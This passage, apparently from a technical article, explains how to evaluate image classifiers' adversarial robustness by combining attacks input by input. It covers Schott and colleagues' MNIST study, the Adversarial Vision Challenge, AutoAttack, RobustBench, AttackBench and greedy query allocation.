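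Multiplying a model's scores by a constant does not change FAB's path, because the constant cancels out of the distance formula. PGD with cross-entropy is sensitive to this scaling. On one CIFAR-10 defence at a budget of 8/255, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing the scores by a million lowered the figure to 12.9%, and a longer step then lowered it to 2.5%. FAB gave 0.3% without any adjustment. FAB still needs gradients that point in a useful direction, so a defence that scrambles their direction can make it fail where a label-only attack would keep working.

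## Taking the smallest perturbation over all attacks, input by input

No attack is the strongest on every model, as the mixed results of PGD, FAB and the Boundary Attack show. Even on the same model, an attack that finds a tiny perturbation for one image may fail on another. Evaluators therefore run several attacks on each input and keep the smallest successful perturbation. They then calculate a median, a mean or a robust accuracy over the test set from these per-input minimums.

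### The rule and its guarantees

Let A be the attack pool, and let dₐ(x) be the size of the perturbation that attack a finds for input x. The estimate for x is

d_A(x) = min over a in A of dₐ(x)

Scionis and colleagues call the result the attack frontier. Restarts and different settings of one attack can count as separate members of the pool.

The estimate never falls below the true minimal distance d(x). Each dₐ(x) is the size of a perturbation that changes the label, so it is at least d(x), and so is the smallest of them.

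Adding an attack b to the pool can never raise the estimate for an input x, because the new estimate is the smaller of d_A(x) and d_b(x). The median distance, the mean distance and the robust accuracy therefore can't rise either. A weak attack wastes computation but doesn't make the estimate worse.

The proof assumes that every stored perturbation changes the label. A randomised model might misclassify an image once and then classify it correctly every time after that. Taking a minimum over many attacks tends to pick out these chance errors, so the estimate can fall below the true value. A programming error that records too small a size has the same effect. Evaluators should rerun the model on the stored images and measure the perturbations again.

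Scionis and colleagues use the second guarantee to save computation when comparing two models. If an established model has been fully evaluated, and a new model's robustness curve is already below the established model's after fewer queries, the evaluator can stop, because more queries cannot raise the new curve. In their example, 4,000 queries per image, a third of the full 12,000, were enough to reject a CIFAR-10 model. This shows that the new model would score lower in the full evaluation, but not that it is truly less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it.

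### Three attacks on three inputs

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on three correctly classified inputs and measures the perturbations in L2. PGD's distances come from runs at several budgets.

| Attack | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Median | Accuracy at budget 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3/3 |
| PGD | 0.5 | failure | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2/3 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2/3 |
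| Smallest for each input | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The best median from a single attack is 0.7, but the median of the smallest distances is 0.6. The difference is larger for robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.65, PGD breaks only input 1 and the Boundary Attack breaks only input 2, so each alone leaves accuracy at 2/3, but together they reduce it to 1/3.

An evaluator who summarises each attack first and then picks the lowest summary gets 0.7 and 2/3, which overstates the robustness shown by the same runs. The gap can be much wider. If three attacks each broke a different third of a test set, robust accuracy would be 67% under each attack alone but zero under all three combined.

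The fast gradient attack contributes nothing here, because another attack did better on every input. The evaluator could not have known that in advance.

### Scoring conventions

Some evaluators leave out inputs the model already misclassifies instead of giving them a distance of 0, which raises the result. With distances of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, dropping the first input raises the median from 0.5 to 0.7. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly, so a report should state which convention it follows.

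A failed attack has no distance to record, so Schott and colleagues count it as infinity. A single infinite value makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs. Other evaluators use a stated cap instead of infinity. In the example, PGD's mean distance is 3.7 with a cap of 10 and 33.7 with a cap of 100, while its median is 0.7 either way. The main reason to prefer medians is that they resist extreme values. The combined row needs no cap because at least one attack succeeded on each input.

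A cap can be justified by the fact that an attacker can always swap the image for a completely different one. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so an evaluation that reports a larger median must be wrong. Under L-infinity, turning any image solid grey takes a perturbation of at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no model can do better than random guessing at that budget.

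The median also misses how easily the weakest inputs break, because it describes a typical input even when each distance is the smallest over all attacks. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes the same objection to robust accuracy, which measures how many inputs an attack breaks within the budget but not how easily it breaks the weakest ones. The paper's proposed audit searches for those inputs, treats a failure at a smaller perturbation as more severe, and separately measures how widespread failures are. An evaluator who already has a distance for every input can publish the whole robustness curve, or at least a low percentile, without running more attacks.

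All distances in one minimum must use the same norm. A perturbation's L-infinity size is never larger than its L2 size, so a minimum over mixed norms would favor perturbations measured in L-infinity even when they are no smaller than the others. The evaluator can still include an attack designed for L-infinity in an L2 minimum by measuring its perturbations in L2.

### Schott and colleagues' MNIST evaluation

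Schott and colleagues used the rule in 2018 to evaluate a new classifier of their own alongside five other models:

- **CNN:** an ordinary convolutional network with no defence.
- **Binary CNN:** a convolutional network that first rounds every pixel to black or white.
- **Nearest neighbour:** a classifier that compares the image with stored examples.
- **Mądry:** Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.
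- **ABS (analysis by synthesis):** the new classifier, with a separate generative model for each digit.
- **Binary ABS:** the same design, with pixels rounded to black or white at test time.

The nearest neighbour model classified 96.9% of unchanged test images correctly, and the others between 98.5% and 99.1%.

The pool included several families of attack. The gradient attacks were FGSM and its L2 version, DeepFool, the basic iterative method and a variant of it with momentum. Schott and colleagues also ran score-based versions, which estimate the gradient from how the model's scores change when the input is changed slightly. The decision-based attacks were the Boundary Attack, the Pointwise Attack and two attacks that add random noise. The pool also included transfer attacks from a substitute model and the Latent Descent attack, which was designed for ABS.

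Rounding pixels to black or white gives no useful gradient, so the gradient attacks on the binary models used an approximation that ignores the rounding. Schott and colleagues then moved each changed pixel either back to its original value or to the rounding threshold of 0.5, which makes the perturbation smaller without changing the model's decision.

Each cell in the L2 results gives the median distance, followed by robust accuracy at a budget of 1.5. A dash means that there is no result:

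| L2 attack | ABS | Binary ABS | Mądry | Nearest neighbour | Binary CNN | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attacks | 4.6 / 94% | 2.5 / 86% | 3.7 / 94% | 5.4 / 90% | 1.4 / 38% | 1.1 / 14% |
| Gaussian noise | 10.9 / 98% | 5.6 / 89% | 5.4 / 96% | ∞ / 91% | 3.4 / 92% | 5.2 / 96% |
| Boundary Attack | 2.6 / 83% | 6.0 / 91% | 1.4 / 37% | 2.9 / 73% | 3.3 / 84% | 1.2 / 21% |
| Pointwise Attack | 4.8 / 94% | 3.1 / 87% | 1.9 / 71% | 3.5 / 89% | 1.9 / 71% | 3.4 / 91% |
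| Fast gradient | – | – | ∞ / 96% | – | 1.4 / 50% | 1.4 / 48% |
| Fast gradient, estimated | 3.5 / 89% | 1.9 / 68% | ∞ / 88% | 3.7 / 79% | 2.8 / 51% | 1.4 / 42% |
| DeepFool | – | – | 9.0 / 91% | – | 1.0 / 11% | 1.2 / 18% |
| DeepFool, estimated | 2.4 / 83% | 1.4 / 41% | 5.1 / 90% | 1.6 / 55% | 0.9 / 5% | 1.3 / 30% |
| Basic iterative | – | – | 4.8 / 88% | – | 1.0 / 11% | 1.1 / 13% |
| Basic iterative, estimated | 3.1 / 87% | 1.6 / 63% | 3.4 / 88% | 1.7 / 62% | ∞ / 50% | 1.1 / 37% |
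| Latent Descent | 2.7 / 85% | 2.6 / 97% | – | – | – | – |
| **Smallest for each image** | 2.3 / 80% | 1.3 / 39% | 1.4 / 35% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.9 / 3% | 1.1 / 8% |

The Mądry column shows why the pool needs different kinds of attacks. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance of more than 5 for this network. The Boundary Attack brought it down to 1.4, while none of the gradient or score-based attacks got below 3.4. The network had trained only on L-infinity perturbations, and its L2 median was barely above the undefended CNN's 1.1.

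Relying on one attack would also have put the models in the wrong order. DeepFool with estimated gradients was the best or nearly the best attack on five of the six models, but using it alone would have put Mądry first, at 5.1 against 2.4 for ABS. Using only the Boundary Attack would have put Binary ABS first with a median of 6.0, more than four times its median under all the attacks combined. None of the seven attacks that ran on all six models gives the same ranking as the combination.

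Taking the minimum over all attacks gave a median perturbation at most 0.1 below that of the best single attack for each model, and robust accuracy 2 to 5 points lower. Most of the benefit in this study came from having at least one effective attack for each model, and a smaller part came from using different attacks for different images.

The next table gives the results for the other two norms in the same form. The budget is 0.3 for L-infinity and 12 changed pixels for L0:

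| Attack | ABS | Binary ABS | Mądry | Nearest neighbour | Binary CNN | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity: transfer attacks | 0.34 / 73% | 0.49 / 88% | 0.39 / 92% | 0.42 / 78% | 0.44 / 85% | 0.08 / 0% |
| FGSM | – | – | 0.45 / 93% | – | 0.43 / 77% | 0.10 / 4% |
| FGSM, estimated | 0.27 / 34% | 0.49 / 85% | 0.47 / 89% | 0.38 / 68% | 0.42 / 71% | 0.10 / 21% |
| DeepFool | – | – | 0.42 / 90% | – | 0.38 / 74% | 0.08 / 0% |
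| DeepFool, estimated | 0.27 / 39% | 0.46 / 78% | 0.53 / 90% | 0.21 / 26% | 0.37 / 67% | 0.09 / 0% |
| Basic iterative | – | – | 0.36 / 90% | – | 0.36 / 70% | 0.08 / 0% |
| Basic iterative, estimated | 0.25 / 13% | 0.49 / 86% | 0.46 / 89% | 0.25 / 43% | ∞ / 70% | 0.08 / 37% |
| Momentum iterative | – | – | 0.34 / 90% | – | 0.37 / 71% | 0.08 / 0% |
| Momentum iterative, estimated | 0.26 / 17% | 0.46 / 85% | 0.36 / 89% | 0.19 / 26% | ∞ / 69% | 0.09 / 36% |
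| **L-infinity: smallest for each image** | 0.23 / 8% | 0.44 / 77% | 0.34 / 88% | 0.19 / 22% | 0.34 / 64% | 0.08 / 0% |
| L0: salt-and-pepper noise | 182.5 / 95% | 158.5 / 96% | 13.5 / 56% | 161 / 88% | 44 / 88% | 44 / 91% |
| Pointwise Attack, ten times | 22 / 78% | 36.5 / 82% | 4 / 0% | 10 / 34% | 11 / 39% | 9 / 19% |
| **L0: smallest for each image** | 22 / 78% | 36 / 82% | 4 / 0% | 10 / 34% | 11 / 38% | 9 / 19% |

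The L-infinity ranking of Mądry and Binary ABS reverses when the budget rises from 0.3 to 0.35. At 0.3, the budget used to train Mądry, its robust accuracy is 88%, compared with 77% for Binary ABS. At 0.35, Mądry is below 50% because its median distance is 0.34, while Binary ABS, with a median of 0.44, is still above 50%. Comparing medians avoids having to choose a budget, and puts Binary ABS ahead. The Binary CNN has the same median as Mądry, which suggests how much protection simple rounding can give on MNIST, where most pixels are already nearly black or white.

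Under L0, changing four pixels was typically enough to fool the Mądry model, compared with nine for the undefended CNN. The L0 pool contained only two attacks, and the noise attack contributed almost nothing, so these distances probably overestimate the true minimum by more than those for the other norms.

The ABS results also call for caution. The ordinary gradient attacks have no entries in the ABS column, so its minimum comes from a weaker set of attacks than Mądry's. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. Latent Descent was meant to compensate, but its median L2 distance was 2.7, larger than the 2.4 from DeepFool with estimated gradients. Their lower bound on the mean L2 distance for ABS was only 0.69. ABS did best under L2 in this evaluation, but that bound doesn't rule out a stronger attack lowering its score substantially.

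### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge turned the minimum rule into the scoring system for a public competition. Participants submitted defended models or attacks, and the organisers ran them against each other on photographs of 64 by 64 pixels from 200 classes. Attacks saw only the model's final label and could make at most 1,000 queries per image. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, defined the score of a model m as

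score(m) = median over images s of [ min over a in A₅ of ‖ŝₐ − s‖₂ ]

Here A₅ is the set of the five best attacks, and ŝₐ is the adversarial image that attack a produces from s against model m. A model with a higher score is more robust. An attack's score was the median size of its perturbations over all images and the five best models, so a lower score was better.

These definitions are circular, because finding the best attacks requires knowing the best models, and vice versa. The organisers therefore fixed the top five in evaluation rounds. In each round, they first tested every model against every attack on 10 images, kept the better half, and repeated the test on more images until ten models and ten attacks remained. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, estimate that for 100 models and 100 attacks this reduced the computation from as much as 925 GPU-days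 to at most 82. The final scores came from 500 secret images.

Several rules kept the minimum meaningful. Models had to give the same image the same label every time, so an attack could not succeed by chance against random outputs. If a model returned an error on a valid image, that image counted as adversarial. If an attack failed, the organisers substituted a uniform grey image. The distance to that image is a sensible cap on the perturbation size, because a model can give the grey image only one label, which is wrong for every photograph outside that class.

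The three tracks drew more than 3,000 submissions, with 352 participants in the model track, 96 in the untargeted attack track and 63 in the targeted one. A team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University won the model and targeted attack tracks. Its defence was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unchanged images against stable output under perturbation. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance. The official score was a median, so this is not the team's official winning margin.

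Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann won the untargeted attack track with an attack that applies the minimum rule internally. It computes two directions from each of 11 substitute models and searches along all 22 for the target model's decision boundary. It then keeps the shortest successful perturbation and refines it with the Boundary Attack. The Petuum team's attack also keeps the shortest of three candidates, measured by L2 length even though two of them come from L-infinity attacks. Brunner and colleagues came second in the targeted track with their biased version of the Boundary Attack, using two of the organisers' baseline models as substitutes.

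The scores measure robustness to attackers with 1,000 label-only queries, so they are loose upper bounds on the true distances. When the organisers later ran gradient attacks with full access to the three winning defences, the defences kept only a small part of their advantage over the baseline models. The winning attacks still came much closer to the results of the gradient attacks than the baseline attacks had, which shows how much the estimate depended on the strength of the attacks in the pool.

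### Per-example reporting

Carlini and colleagues recommend the same rule for robust accuracy. Let f be 1 if the model still classifies the attacked input correctly and 0 if it doesn't. They ask evaluators to report

mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ]

and not

min over a of [ mean over x of f(a(x)) ]

The first formula counts an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The second gives the accuracy under the single most successful attack. In the three-input example, the formulas give 1/3 and 2/3, respectively. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble behind the RobustBench ranking, also counts an input as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds.

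Their main argument is that per-example results make models comparable. Without them, an evaluation may show only that one model is more robust against attack X and another against attack Y. In Schott and colleagues' L2 results, for example, ABS has a larger median perturbation than Mądry under the Boundary Attack (2.6 against 1.4), but a smaller one under the basic iterative method with estimated gradients (3.1 against 3.4). An attacker would use whichever attack works, so the useful comparison is between the combined medians, 2.3 for ABS and 1.4 for Mądry. This comparison still requires the same threat model for both, and its fairness depends on which attacks are in the pool. A model can come out ahead because fewer attacks apply to it, as the missing gradient attacks on ABS show.

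Per-example results also help find faulty attacks. Gradient attacks have more information than label-only ones, so Carlini and colleagues expect very few inputs on which a gradient attack fails and a label-only attack succeeds. This happened on input 2 in the example, where PGD failed but the Boundary Attack found a perturbation of 0.6. An evaluator who saw only the two medians, both 0.7, would have no reason to suspect a problem with PGD.

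Carlini and colleagues concede that the most successful single attack often comes very close to the per-example result. Schott and colleagues' L2 results are consistent with this, with gaps of 2 to 5 points. But the most successful attack differed between models, so running only one is still not enough.

The practical objection to using many attacks is the computation required. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark designed to test many models quickly, rejects a pool of 11 attacks as too slow because every image must be attacked 11 times, and relies on a few fast attacks instead. This is reasonable for a first screening, but a model might do well only because those attacks work badly on it. A smaller pool can avoid much of this risk if its attacks fail for different reasons. Carlini and colleagues give the basic iterative method and PGD as an example of a poor pairing, because the two are nearly identical,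 and suggest replacing one of them with a different kind of attack.

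## Which attacks to combine and how much computation to give each

Adding an attack to the pool lowers the estimate only on inputs where it finds a smaller perturbation than the others did. Suppose every image in a test set has an adversarial example within the budget, and two attacks each fail to find one on 10% of the images. Running both leaves the estimated robust accuracy at 10% if they fail on the same images, but lowers it to about 1% if their failures are independent.

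The basic iterative method and PGD are nearly identical, so combining them adds little. A saturated softmax or a rounding step inside the model stops both. Restarting PGD from another random point can help it escape a local maximum, but it doesn't help if the gradient is zero everywhere.

### Attacks that fail for different reasons

| Kind of attack | Information it uses | Common reasons for failure |
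|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient of a loss at the current point | Gradients that vanish or point in useless directions |
| Score-based | Class scores for each image it submits | Too few queries, or scores that hardly respond to small changes |
| Label-only | Final label for each image it submits | Far too few queries, or random outputs |
| Transfer | Gradients of a different model | The two models have different adversarial examples |

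A transfer attack runs PGD or a similar method on a substitute model, then submits the resulting images to the target and keeps those that the target misclassifies. It never computes the target's gradients, so masking them doesn't protect the target. Its success depends on the substitute. In Schott and colleagues' L2 results, transfer attacks matched the best median distance on the undefended network but were among the weakest attacks on the nearest neighbour classifier.

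An evaluator can often choose a better substitute than an outsider could. Many defences add a component to an existing network, and the network without that component is a natural substitute. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 defence that adds a neural differential equation block to a published robust model. The defence's robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding Auto-PGD examples computed on the published model lowered it to 64.20%, below the published model's robust accuracy of 66.56%.

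### A measured case: adding Carlini–Wagner to PGD

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, needed points close to the decision boundary for a study of how to explain a classifier's output. For each image they ran PGD at five to seven budgets, then the Carlini–Wagner attack, then Auto-PGD, and kept the closest adversarial example. Unlike PGD, Carlini–Wagner minimises the perturbation's length along with the margin. The table gives mean L2 distances for six ResNet-50 networks:

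| Model | PGD | With Carlini–Wagner | With Auto-PGD as well | Images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 0.549 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, trained under L2 at 3.0 | 2.870 | 2.617 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, trained under L-infinity at 4/255 | 2.385 | 2.058 | 2.058 | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, trained under L-infinity at 8/255 | 2.378 | 1.949 | 1.949 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.412 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
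| CIFAR-10, trained under L2 at 0.5 | 1.288 | 1.096 | 1.096 | 99.9% |

The second attack cut the mean distance by 9% on the L2-trained ImageNet model and by 71% on the standard CIFAR-10 model, but made almost no difference on the standard ImageNet model. The size of the gain therefore depends on more than whether a model had adversarial training.

The share of images broken stayed the same in every row, to one decimal place, so Carlini–Wagner shortened perturbations that PGD had already found and broke practically no new images. Some of the improvement probably comes from the coarse spacing of PGD's budgets. The budgets for the robust ImageNet models were the whole numbers from 1 to 6, and the smallest budget for the standard CIFAR-10 model was 0.2, already above the final mean of 0.120. A binary search between each image and PGD's result for it might have recovered part of the gain in about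 ten queries.

Auto-PGD added nothing on any of the six models, even on images that the other attacks had missed, where it could have helped. It is similar to PGD, and it ran only at the largest budget used for each model, so it had little chance of finding a shorter perturbation.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences that leaves the user nothing to tune. It contains:

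- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, in nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the shortest perturbation by following the boundary, with the same nine targets and 100 steps for each.
- Square Attack, a score-based attack, in one run of 5,000 queries.

**Auto-PGD's step size.** Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls, starts with a step of 2ε. With g for the gradient and η for the step size, an L-infinity update is

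z = Π(xᵏ + η · sign(g))

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + 0.75(z − xᵏ) + 0.25(xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹))

The last term is the momentum. In a run of 100 steps, the attack reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and its highest loss has not improved since then.

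For example, the step size stays the same only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. After each halving, the attack returns to the best point it has found. It explores the permitted region with long steps early on, then refines the result with shorter ones. The checkpoints are spaced in proportion to the total number of steps, so a longer run spends more steps exploring.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models defended against L-infinity perturbations. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. With DLR, it reduced average robust accuracy to 48.53%, about two points lower than the best fixed-step version did. It did worse mostly on models with masked gradients for which a constant step of 2ε was best, probably because such long steps make the search partly random.

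**The targeted DLR loss.** The ordinary DLR loss has the gap between the highest and third-highest scores as its denominator. A targeted attack replaces the runner-up in the numerator with a chosen class t. With the old denominator, choosing the third-highest class would give a loss of exactly −1 at every point where the ranking stayed the same, and its gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein therefore changed the denominator. With z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ for the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores, the loss is

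−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

If the correct class scores 10 and the next three score 6, 2 and 0, targeting the class that scores 2 gives −8/9.

The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR and ImageNet models, by up to 12.5 points. The targeted version had an advantage, though, because it ran nine times per image and the untargeted version only five. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually better.

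**Square Attack.** Under L-infinity, Square Attack picks a random square in the image and changes each colour channel by +ε or −ε across the whole square. It keeps the change if this shrinks the correct class's lead, and otherwise tries another square. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds. Each trial takes one forward pass and no gradient, so the attack can still succeed against a model whose gradients are useless.

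Square Attack can also miss adversarial examples, because it always changes values by the full budget. In the parabola example, with a budget of 0.2 around (0.6, 0.3), it could try only the four corners of the permitted region. The lowest score at any corner is 0.05, so all four keep the correct label. PGD with steps of 0.1 found an adversarial example at (0.5, 0.1), which lies on one side of the region, between two corners. Gradient attacks and Square Attack can therefore each find adversarial examples that the other misses.

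### Running the attacks only on survivors

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and drops each image once an attack succeeds on it. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the RobustBench project's documentation, includes an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and two Auto-PGD runs. The model classified 46 images correctly before the attacks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 19 of them. The DLR version then attacked only the remaining 27 and succeeded on one more, leaving 26 of the 50 images, or 52%, still classified correctly.

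Running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break gives the same robust accuracy as running every attack on every image, since one successful attack is enough to count an image as not robust. This saves the most computation on weak models. Scionis and colleagues counted AutoAttack's queries per image, including backward passes, and found averages from 183 on a model with no robust accuracy to 7,566 on a model with 77.1% robust accuracy.

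Skipping images that an earlier attack has already broken has two drawbacks. AutoAttack reports whether each image survived at one perturbation size, not how far it is from the decision boundary. The number of images each attack breaks also depends on the order in which the attacks run. The DLR run's single success does not show that it is the weaker attack, since it might have broken most of the first 19 images if it had been run on them.

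The number of images also affects how accurate the estimate is. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the model in the example had 59.53% robust accuracy under all four attacks together, higher than the 52% from two attacks on 50 images. With 50 images, the standard error is about 7 points, far more than a fourth or fifth attack usually changes the estimate. With 1,000 images, it falls to about 1.5 points. An evaluator who wants an accurate estimate of the model's overall robustness should therefore enlarge a very small test set before adding more restarts.

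### What AutoAttack found in published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published or submitted defence papers, leaving out models with random outputs. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model it was 0.03 points higher, and that paper had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Some of the papers had tested only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not gaps of 30 points.

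These five models show how the attacks differed. The entries are robust accuracies in percent, at a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, replacement for cross-entropy in training | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
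| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes. FAB broke none of the images the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack lowered accuracy to 20.44%. That estimate was still too high, because Square Attack alone, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, lowered accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

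Across all 49 models, Auto-PGD with DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. Its result was always less than 12 points worse than the best of the four, while the largest gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Square Attack found a lower robust accuracy than reported on only 17 models, but these included all nine MNIST models. Combining the four attacks image by image gave a robust accuracy at most 2.2 points lower than the best single attack. As in Schott and colleagues' study, a varied pool helped mostly because at least one attack worked on each model.

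Croce and Hein adapted the pool for nine further models with random outputs. They averaged 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step and mostly left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a small random change can undo them. Robust accuracy was again lower than reported for every model, and more than 10 points lower for seven of them.

### How RobustBench uses AutoAttack

RobustBench lists more than 120 models and tests each with AutoAttack, using one perturbation budget per dataset and norm. Its documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, use no randomness when classifying, and run no optimisation loop for each input. Defences that break these rules often hinder gradient attacks without moving the decision boundary. AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks is therefore easier to trust on RobustBench models than on an arbitrary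 model.

The leading model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity table scores 73.71% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The second entry adds an operator to the leading model and scores 73.10%. AutoAttack alone had given it 75.28%, which would have put it first, but Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient for the new operator found more adversarial examples. The best scores in other RobustBench rankings are 84.97% for CIFAR-10 under L2 at 0.5, 59.68% for ImageNet under L-infinity at 4/255, and 42.66% for CIFAR-100 under L-infinity at 8/255. The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table date from 2024, so the table may not include the most robust model of 2026.

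### AttackBench's optimality index

AutoAttack's score does not show how much a different pool would lower it. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by comparing each attack with the smallest perturbations that a larger pool finds. As Scionis and colleagues describe the method, it draws one robustness curve for the attack and another for the per-input minimum over the pool. Let ε* be the budget at which the pool's curve reaches zero, and let C be the model's accuracy on unchanged inputs. The optimality index is

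(C × ε* − area under the attack's curve) / (C × ε* − area under the pool's curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε*. An index of 1 means that the attack's curve coincides with the pool's, and 0 means that the attack broke nothing before ε*.

Take the earlier example of three attacks on three inputs, where the smallest distances were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Here C is 1 and ε* is 0.7. The area under each curve is the mean distance, with anything above 0.7 counted as 0.7:

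| Attack | Distances found | Area up to 0.7 | Optimality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.700 | 0 |
| PGD | 0.5, failure, 0.7 | 0.633 | 0.67 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| Smallest for each input | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.600 | 1 |

The index depends on the pool. Without the Boundary Attack, the smallest distances would be 0.5, 1.2 and 0.7, and ε* would rise to 1.2. PGD's failure on the second input would then count as 1.2, so its curve would coincide with the pool's and its index would be 1, the maximum, even though its perturbations would be the same as before. A high index can therefore mean that an attack is strong or that the rest of the pool is weak.

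AttackBench ranks individual attacks by their average index over several models. This ranking is not enough to choose a good combination, because the two best attacks may succeed on the same inputs. AttackBench also gives every attack the same number of queries, although some stop improving early.

### Choosing a combination under a query limit

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended the index from single attacks to combinations. They ran seven gradient methods that search directly for small perturbations, including FMN and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its radius as it runs. They added five random restarts where a method allowed it, and also ran each method towards the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries. The smallest distances over all runs form the attack frontier.

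Running the whole pool on every new model would take too much computation, so they used a greedy algorithm to choose a cheaper combination:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For every attack, consider raising its allowance to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Divide each increase in the average optimality index by the number of extra queries it takes.
4. Make the change with the highest result.
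5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the limit leaves no room for another change or no change improves the index.

Suppose that 100 more queries for one attack would raise the index by 0.5 percentage points, and 400 more for another would raise it by 1.2. The algorithm picks the first option because it gains more per query. Choosing one step at a time does not guarantee the best combination, but there are too many possible allocations to check them all.

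Scionis and colleagues chose the allocations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. They saved combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the previous one. The average index differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points between the two sets of models, so the allocations carried over well to new defences of similar kinds.

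The table counts the held-out models on which the 12,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack:

| Norm | Whole robustness curve | AutoAttack's usual budget | Average advantage at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

Under L2, the new combination is clearly stronger than AutoAttack. It reduced one ImageNet model's robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack, and even its 4,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the usual budget. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at its usual budget, and it averaged at most 6,691 queries per image.

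The whole-curve comparison is less fair to AutoAttack. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where a robustness curve falls steeply and then flattens, a straight line between two of its points lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker. The differences in the index were mostly below one percentage point under L-infinity, small enough for this to matter. Unlike AutoAttack, the new combinations also came from the pool of attacks that defined the frontier. However, AutoAttack needed ten runs to produce a curve that the combination produced in one.

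The chosen allocations complicate the advice to avoid near-copies. Of the 12,000 queries under L-infinity, 8,700 went to random restarts of methods already in the combination. But tripling the allowance from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average index only from 99.29% to 99.57%, so the additional runs added little. The pool had no score-based, label-only or transfer attacks, so the algorithm could not choose a different kind of attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool cannot faithfully test defences that mask gradients. For such a model, spending 5,000 queries on Square Attack would probably be more useful than spending another 5,000 on gradient restarts.

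### Ranking models without choosing a budget
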